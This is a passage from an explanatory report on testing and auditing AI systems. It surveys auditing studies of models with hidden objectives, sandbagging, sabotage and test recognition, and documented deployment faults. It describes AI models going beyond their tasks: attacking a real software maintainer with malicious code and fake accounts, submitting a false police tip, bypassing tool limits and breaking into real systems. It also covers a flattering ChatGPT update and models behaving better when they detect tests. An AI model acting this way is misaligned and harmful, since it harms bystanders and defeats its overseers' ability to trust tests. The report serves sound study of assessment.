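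Marks and colleagues invented 52 such quirks. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on fictitious documents that described the quirks as research findings, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this aim.

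Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams used several kinds of evidence. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Some of these components related to reward models and their biases. The teams also tried unusual prompts, which drew out information that ordinary conversation would not, and searched the training data, which contained the fictitious documents.

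Those documents made the task easier than a real assessment, because a company's training data will rarely contain a written description of the fault. The comparison between levels of access is also weak, since only one team worked from outside and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. Every team examined a faulty model, so the experiment could not show how often assessors would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

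### Decoys and concealed abilities

A later experiment included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning that they do worse on a test than they could. This would be dangerous in a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

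One group prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. Some of the harmless ones had distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-answer. A second group had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. Its members could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at the models' internal activity, but could not retrain them. They classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they were willing to see deployed was a sandbagger, and they suspected all three harmless ones.

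The assessors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. Their best method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. In analysis after the game, this training brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also raised the scores of some harmless ones. The method is therefore better for removing the fault than for detecting it. A developer could apply it to every model before measuring how dangerous the model is, without knowing which ones sandbag.

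Anthropic got a much better result when it tested its own pre-release audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor, working with an automated agent, three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The result was probably better mainly because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas the sandbagging models came from people who were trying to fool the assessors. Each experiment used only five models, so neither gives a reliable success rate.

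### Auditing by machine

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an exercise once they have learned the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as assessors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel with its test models and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained out most of the models' willingness to confess. An automated investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to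 ten guesses each time.

Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, without reading or altering the target's internal activity. Tools that did read or alter internal activity did worse. They helped a little with the easiest targets, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but reduced success on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

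The investigator's scores were low partly because it used its tools badly. When it examined a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, one tool showed internal activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a more capable one might have used the clue better. The low scores are therefore not an upper limit on what assessors could achieve.

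### Access and the developer's cooperation

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that assessors who see only a system's outputs will miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. They want assessors to be able to examine and retrain the model itself, and to see related material such as training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Assessors could work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection to protect trade secrets.

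The experiments support some parts of this more than others. Training data helped the successful teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, and retraining produced the one clear advance in the sandbagging game. The evidence that looking inside a model helps is mixed, since *AuditBench* found the best outside tools more effective. But its investigator had no training data and could not retrain the models, so it does not test the most promising kinds of inside access.

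Even some outside methods need the developer's help. The best tool in *AuditBench* has the model continue raw text without a chat format, which many commercial services don't allow. Ramakrishnan observes that outside testers depend on the companies' permission. That dependence therefore affects the quality of their findings as well as whether they can begin. A law that required an independent assessment without specifying access could leave the assessors in the position of the fourth team.

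These experiments suggest that inside access would make both assessors and expert witnesses much better at finding hidden faults. They do not prove that assessors have an advantage, because a court can order a developer to hand over the same material.

### How many failures a clean test allows

Assessors often look for a fault by running a system many times and counting its failures. Suppose they run n independent tests that resemble real use, and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, it has a probability of 1 − p of passing each test and (1 − p)ⁿ of passing every one. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

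(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. The 3 is simply the natural logarithm of 20, and anyone who wanted 99% confidence instead of 95% would use 4.6. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests may therefore still fail up to three times in 10,000 uses, or about 3,000 times in ten million. The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. Lowering that limit to 30 would take a million tests without a failure.

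Testing works much better for errors that happen often. If a hospital tests its sepsis alert on 400 past cases and the alert catches 80% of them, its true detection rate is probably within about four percentage points of that, provided future patients resemble past ones. Assessors can also measure many of the ordinary mistakes that hiring tools and credit scores make with a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The 3/n limit is a serious problem mainly where a single failure could do great harm.

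The rule stops working if the tests do not resemble use. For example, a chatbot might fail only in long conversations, which make up 2% of its ten million uses but only ten of its 10,000 tests. Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in long conversations, which allows about 52,000 failures instead of 3,000. If the assessors tested no long conversations, their results would set no limit on failures there. The example is realistic, because OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges.

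Assessors also choose difficult cases, which makes sense if they want to find faults quickly. One failure proves that a fault exists. But assessors can't use the results to estimate how often the fault will occur in use, and they can't apply the 3/n rule if nothing fails.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model would give a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A language model picks its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so someone who can see those probabilities can often work out that a bad answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, without having to wait for one.

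Jones and colleagues then look at how the worst prompt's chance of producing a bad answer rises as they try more prompts. Suppose that chance is one in a billion for the worst of 10 prompts, one in ten million for the worst of 100, and one in 100,000 for the worst of 1,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a bad answer one time in ten. (The researchers plot the probabilities on a scale that keeps the forecast from rising above 1.) The developer has good reason to expect bad answers after a wide release, even though no test has failed yet.

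The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had sampled, and for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. This relaxes the 3/n limit considerably, but assessors must still know which behaviour to measure and use prompts that resemble those users will send, because the pattern might not hold for a new kind of prompt. Assessors may also need the developer's cooperation to see the model's word probabilities.

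### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released the month before, could attack computer networks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off some of the model's safeguards and connected it to the internet to give it the tools a real attacker would have.

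Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to reach its target through a stranger's open-source software by submitting malicious code to the project and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records that the attempt did no real-world harm. The institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July when it noticed unusual data leaving the research systems.

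While measuring a skill, the testers came across a fault in the model's conduct. During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona", as if he or she were part of the exercise. This may have been an honest mistake, in which case the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. A single transcript could not settle this, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the event with simulated tools and no internet connection.

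The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. They then had the model continue from that point 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. They also asked it separately what it thought of the attack.

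With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

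The replays are strong evidence against the honest-mistake explanation. They also show that asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for watching it. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. But the size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

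Järviniemi and colleagues could see each model's full reasoning, which companies don't normally show to customers. In the replays, Mythos 5's reasoning often included the argument that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found were for carrying on with the task. They suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

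Replaying an incident is a way to trace its cause, so it could help a court as much as an assessor. It weakens the premise that nobody can work out why an opaque system did harm, at least when someone has the logs and can still run the same version of the model.

### What a hundred further scenarios revealed

To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model with a permitted target might attack an outsider instead. They ran each scenario several times on eight models and counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

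| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
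| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. Assessors therefore found a serious fault in an opaque model in time for the developer to act. But earlier incidents had already shown them what to look for, which helped them greatly.

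By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs put the rate for Opus 5.5 below 1%, and 500 put the rate for GPT-5.5 below 0.6%. But the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios. If each model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, there would be only 100 separate tests, and the upper limit would be 3% for both. GPT-5.5 also refrained mainly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might attack if doing so were easier.

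### Models that recognise tests

A test result may also mislead if the model recognises the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

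The newest figures, from the 100 scenarios, cover two kinds of recognition. One is a model noticing that its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. A model that notices this might attack a person it believes to be fictional but leave a real one alone, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.

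A model may also suspect that someone is testing its conduct, and behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, though when asked afterwards it identified the purpose in 45% of cases. Anthropic's newer models suspected a test of their conduct much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test.

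The effect on the 3/n rule can be large. Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper limit on failures over ten million uses rises from 3,000 to 30,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record gives no evidence of how it behaves in use.

Models also sometimes mistake real situations for simulations. OpenAI found signs that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal work, although the work was real. Mythos 5 wrote that a maintainer it was attacking was simulated, but the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise assessors to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes that its situation isn't real.

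More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but realism was part of what made the July test dangerous. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards and resumed most of its testing only once it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring test runs in real time. Fully simulated tests protect bystanders, but each new release among the three OpenAI models in the table was better than the last at noticing the simulation.

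### From planted faults to real ones

Laboratory experiments are good for comparing methods, because researchers can give the same faulty model to assessors with different tools or levels of access. They are much less useful for predicting how often a real assessment will succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident. The faults in the sandbagging game may instead be harder to find than accidental ones, because the people who made its models wanted the assessors to fail.

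How researchers plant a fault also affects the score. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often models with planted biases put those biases into words and how well an auditing agent did from outside. A laboratory can therefore make auditing look easy or hard by building models that put their faults into words more or less often, and nobody knows how often future models will do so.

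Success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing the false-alarm rate and the share of systems that are faulty. Suppose five systems in 100 have a serious hidden fault. Assessors who find 58% of such faults, the best rate in *AuditBench*, but wrongly flag 20% of the sound systems will flag about 22 systems, of which about three are faulty. *AuditBench* cannot measure the false-alarm rate because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour, and no experiment with planted faults can show how common real ones are.

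The assessors in these experiments were also under no pressure from a client or a launch date, and the organisers decided in advance what access they would get. None of the experiments covered a hospital alert or a hiring tool, where the fault may lie outside the model, in how staff respond to it or in how the data represent people.

Some faults may not appear until after an assessment ends. Anthropic added a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model's behaviour before using the model more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while it was monitoring the model in internal use.

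## Faults discovered in systems already in use

Faults found in real systems are a better guide to what assessors overlook in practice than faults planted by researchers, who choose what kind of fault to plant. Five cases are fairly well documented: a hospital sepsis alert, a score that helps decide who gets extra medical care, a large group of AI medical devices, an update to ChatGPT, and AI models that misbehaved on live websites while their developer was testing or using them. For most of them, we can find out what the developer had checked beforehand, who discovered the fault, and whether a better assessment could have caught it.

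### A sepsis alert that learned from doctors' own decisions

More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis alert. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the alert against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

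At the threshold studied, the alert missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. For every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients had sepsis, and the software flagged 22 of them along with 159 patients who did not have it. Staff were already treating many of the 22. Only about one alert in 38 identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is when an alert is most useful.

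The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two sets of figures differ. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although researchers already knew that billing codes were unreliable. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

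Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, which differed from theirs. But the Michigan definition is more useful, because a hospital gains little from a warning about a patient its doctors are already treating.

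An assessor could have found this before deployment. The researchers needed only the scores and ordinary hospital records, and any large hospital could have run the alert silently for a few months and done the same analysis. Testing at one hospital would not have been enough, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

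Epic's first sepsis model was opaque only because Epic kept it secret. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient, and an expert with access could have read the weights. In 2022 Epic replaced it with a version that combines many small decision trees, which is much harder to read but works better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same systems. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, agree well with the outside results this time.

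Some problems remain. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version.

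### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

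The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

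The developer had left race out of the software's inputs. The bias arose because the software predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Costs are a plausible stand-in for need, because sick people usually receive more care. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for White patients. Because of this gap, more accurate cost predictions led the software to underestimate more severely how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the gap, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

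The Society of Actuaries had evaluated this product along with nine other leading algorithms, measuring accuracy by how well each predicted costs. A check for racial bias by that standard would have found little, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

To find the fault, an assessor had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. There was already reason to ask, since researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had unusual access to the software's inputs, outputs and objective. They trained new models on the hospital's data, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, compared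 with 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that would flare up.

Human review corrected very little of the bias. Doctors made many of the final decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias, measured as the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients, by 84%, without any new kind of data.

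### Medical devices cleared without clinical tests

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the FDA checks that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to test the new device on new patients first. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 cleared AI devices with its database of recalls up to November 2024.

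Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market. The manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

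Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. For example, if 4% of validated devices were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

This supports testing before deployment, but the study cannot prove that testing made the difference, because a careful company may both test more and design better devices. The researchers also relied on the FDA's public summaries, so some of the "unvalidated" devices may have had tests that the summaries left out. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that their products have more users, who notice more faults.

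The study does not describe individual faults, so it does not show how many a clinical trial would have caught. The early timing suggests that many appeared quickly in ordinary use, and a trial of a few months has a fair chance of revealing such faults.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

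OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. According to the company, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

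OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. None of the tests that informed the launch measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could stop a launch focused on people who wanted to use the model to do harm.

Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these comments but released it because users had responded favourably. It later said this was the wrong decision.

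The user trial was a poor check on this fault because people often like being flattered. It measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up reward that had helped cause the problem. Epic made a similar mistake when it judged its alert by clinicians' actions, and so did the actuaries when they judged a cost predictor by how well it predicted cost. In all three cases, the test was weakest at detecting the fault that the system had.

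A specific test for flattery would probably have caught the problem, and OpenAI has since added one. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. This promise may be hard to carry out because testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates. OpenAI has not published how often such misgivings proved unfounded.

### Harm during testing and internal use

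A system can also do damage before its release. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

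The form that drew the most attention was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but it had no such information. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune reported in October 2026 that the message was sent in July and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

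The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been available to customers since October 2025, so Anthropic had already assessed it. But Anthropic admits in the system card, the safety report released with the model, that some of the tests were uninformative. It withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model had shown clear signs of recognising them as tests, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his website.

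More serious incidents happened before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model broke into real systems during pre-deployment tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Someone could have exposed the error with almost no effort by trying to open an outside web page from the test environment before the tests began.

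The incidents were hard to find afterwards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not find a fourth incident until August. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

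These cases mean that the test itself needs a risk assessment. A rule that applied only to public release would miss harm from testing and from a company's internal use. Assessment before release still makes sense, since a model that attacks strangers' computers in a test could do far more damage once it has millions of users.

### Why the earlier checks failed

| Case | What the developer or others checked first | How the fault came to light | Main failure |
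|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Accuracy, using billing codes and clinicians' actions | Study by university researchers | Wrong measure, and results that did not carry over to other hospitals |
| Health-risk score | Accuracy at predicting costs | Study by university researchers | Wrong measure |
| AI medical devices | For many, no reported clinical test | Recalls | Never assessed on patients |
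| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, expert opinion and a small user trial | OpenAI's monitoring and users' reactions | Warning overruled |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | The model, but not the test environment's internet connection | Anthropic's search of its records | Never assessed |

The categories overlap. OpenAI overruled a warning partly because it trusted the wrong measure. Some of the recalled devices had gone through clinical tests and still turned out to be faulty.

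A legal duty to assess would help most with systems that nobody has tested. It would have done little about the health-risk score, which had already passed a professional evaluation, unless the law also gave someone outside the industry a say in what to measure. In the ChatGPT case, the people with misgivings needed the power to delay the launch, or at least to make OpenAI investigate their concern first.

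All five faults could have been found before deployment. The closest to an exception is the effect of false alarms on hospital staff. An assessor can count the alarms in advance, but cannot be sure how soon tired nurses will start to ignore them. Some of the device recalls may also have involved faults that could be found only in use.

The right test is much easier to name once someone has found the fault, so these cases do not show that assessors could have foreseen almost everything. Criticism is fairest where the relevant facts were known at the time, as they were with the billing codes and the lower spending on Black patients. OpenAI had also discussed flattery before the launch. The developers failed to foresee the faults or to act on what they knew, but other people had the knowledge to predict them. This is a reason to involve outsiders in an assessment, and it weakens the idea that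 AI systems fail in ways nobody could expect.

### Monitoring after deployment

Even good assessors will miss some faults. Mantelero wanted "algorithm vigilance", modelled on the monitoring of medicines, so that regulators and the organisations using an algorithm could react quickly if it behaved in an unexpected and dangerous way. His example was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched in 2016. Within a day, Twitter users had taught it to make racist remarks.

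Drug regulators monitor medicines after approval because clinical trials, like tests of AI systems, are usually too small to reveal very rare harm. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions, and the regulator looks for illnesses that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. It can then add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

Finding and correcting faults should in some ways be easier with software, which can record everything it does. A developer that runs a system on its own computers can also withdraw a bad version quickly, as OpenAI did. But 108 of the 182 medical device recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

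The comparison works less well for harm that nobody notices. A patient who gets a rash after taking a pill may suspect the pill and tell a doctor. But a patient whom the health-risk score ranked too low would have had nothing to report, and neither would the doctor. Only someone who compared data on both the health and the costs of thousands of patients could have seen that fault. Comparing outcomes this way may be impossible for hiring tools, because an employer seldom learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

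A system in use can also change the evidence about its own accuracy. The 2026 study of Epic's alert counted patients as having sepsis if their organs were failing and doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Suppose the alert flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have sepsis. If it also prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the study will count them as sepsis cases too, and the alert will appear to have been right 250 times. Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results, though recorded sepsis rates did not rise when the hospitals switched models. They would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Silent testing is much easier before staff start relying on a system.

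A medicine is also the same in every pharmacy, whereas hospitals can run different versions of an alert with different thresholds, and Epic lets them retrain the new version on their own patients. A national database of faults would therefore have to record the version and settings for each fault. Wong, Currey and colleagues sensibly advise each hospital to check the alert on its own patients, but a small hospital with no data scientists may be unable to do this.

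Someone also has to look at the records. OpenAI was watching how people used its update and noticed the problem in two days. Anthropic had a transcript of the January break-in for months before anyone found it. Academics whom nobody had required to investigate made the fault in the sepsis alert widely known three years after the alert's release. Lee and colleagues suggest giving some devices a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirming data. This would make monitoring a condition of staying on the market and put the burden of proof on the company.

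Even quick monitoring cannot replace assessment. Mantelero points out that a human error usually affects one case, while a badly designed algorithm repeats its error for everyone in a similar situation. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools like the health-risk score to about 200 million Americans a year, so a fault can affect a very large number of people before anyone finds it.

### The faults that leave no record

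All five cases are failures of some kind, which makes assessment before deployment look worse than it may be. When assessors catch a fault early, the developer usually fixes it or abandons the system, and the public never hears about it. The public knows about Amazon's abandoned hiring software only because people familiar with the project talked to Reuters.

Suppose that 100 new systems each have a serious fault. Assessors catch 70 of the faults before deployment, and ten of the other 30 eventually come to light. Someone who collects the known cases will find ten failures of assessment and no successes. If the assessors had caught only ten faults, and a third of the remaining 90 had come to light, the same person would find 30 failures and still no successes. Assessment would appear to fail every time in both scenarios, even though the assessors caught seven times as many faults in the first.

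The study of recalls partly avoids this problem because it compares devices that had reported clinical tests with devices that did not. But it covers only devices that the FDA cleared. Devices with reported tests may have been recalled less often because testing exposed the worst designs and companies never submitted them, which is what supporters of testing hope for. Or better companies may be more likely to run tests. Choosing between these explanations would require information about the devices that never reached the market.

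Known faults are also a poor way to compare developers. Researchers could study the sepsis alert because hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to patients, while an equally inaccurate hiring tool might never be studied. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own mistakes, and a company that kept no records might seem safer than either because it would have had nothing to publish.

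To estimate how often assessment works, researchers would need to know what assessors found before deployment and what developers did about it. Some developers now publish part of this information, and some laws require an assessment that outsiders can read.

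## What happened where assessment before release was required

New York City requires employers to publish bias statistics about their hiring software, and Canada requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people. Both rules have been in force long enough for there to be a record of what happened. The EU will require developers to show that high-risk systems meet a detailed set of legal requirements, but it has postponed the date. Developers of frontier models face newer rules, mostly about what they must publish.

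### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

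The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 as long as the employer publishes the figure. Rejected candidates could cite that figure in a discrimination suit under other laws, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

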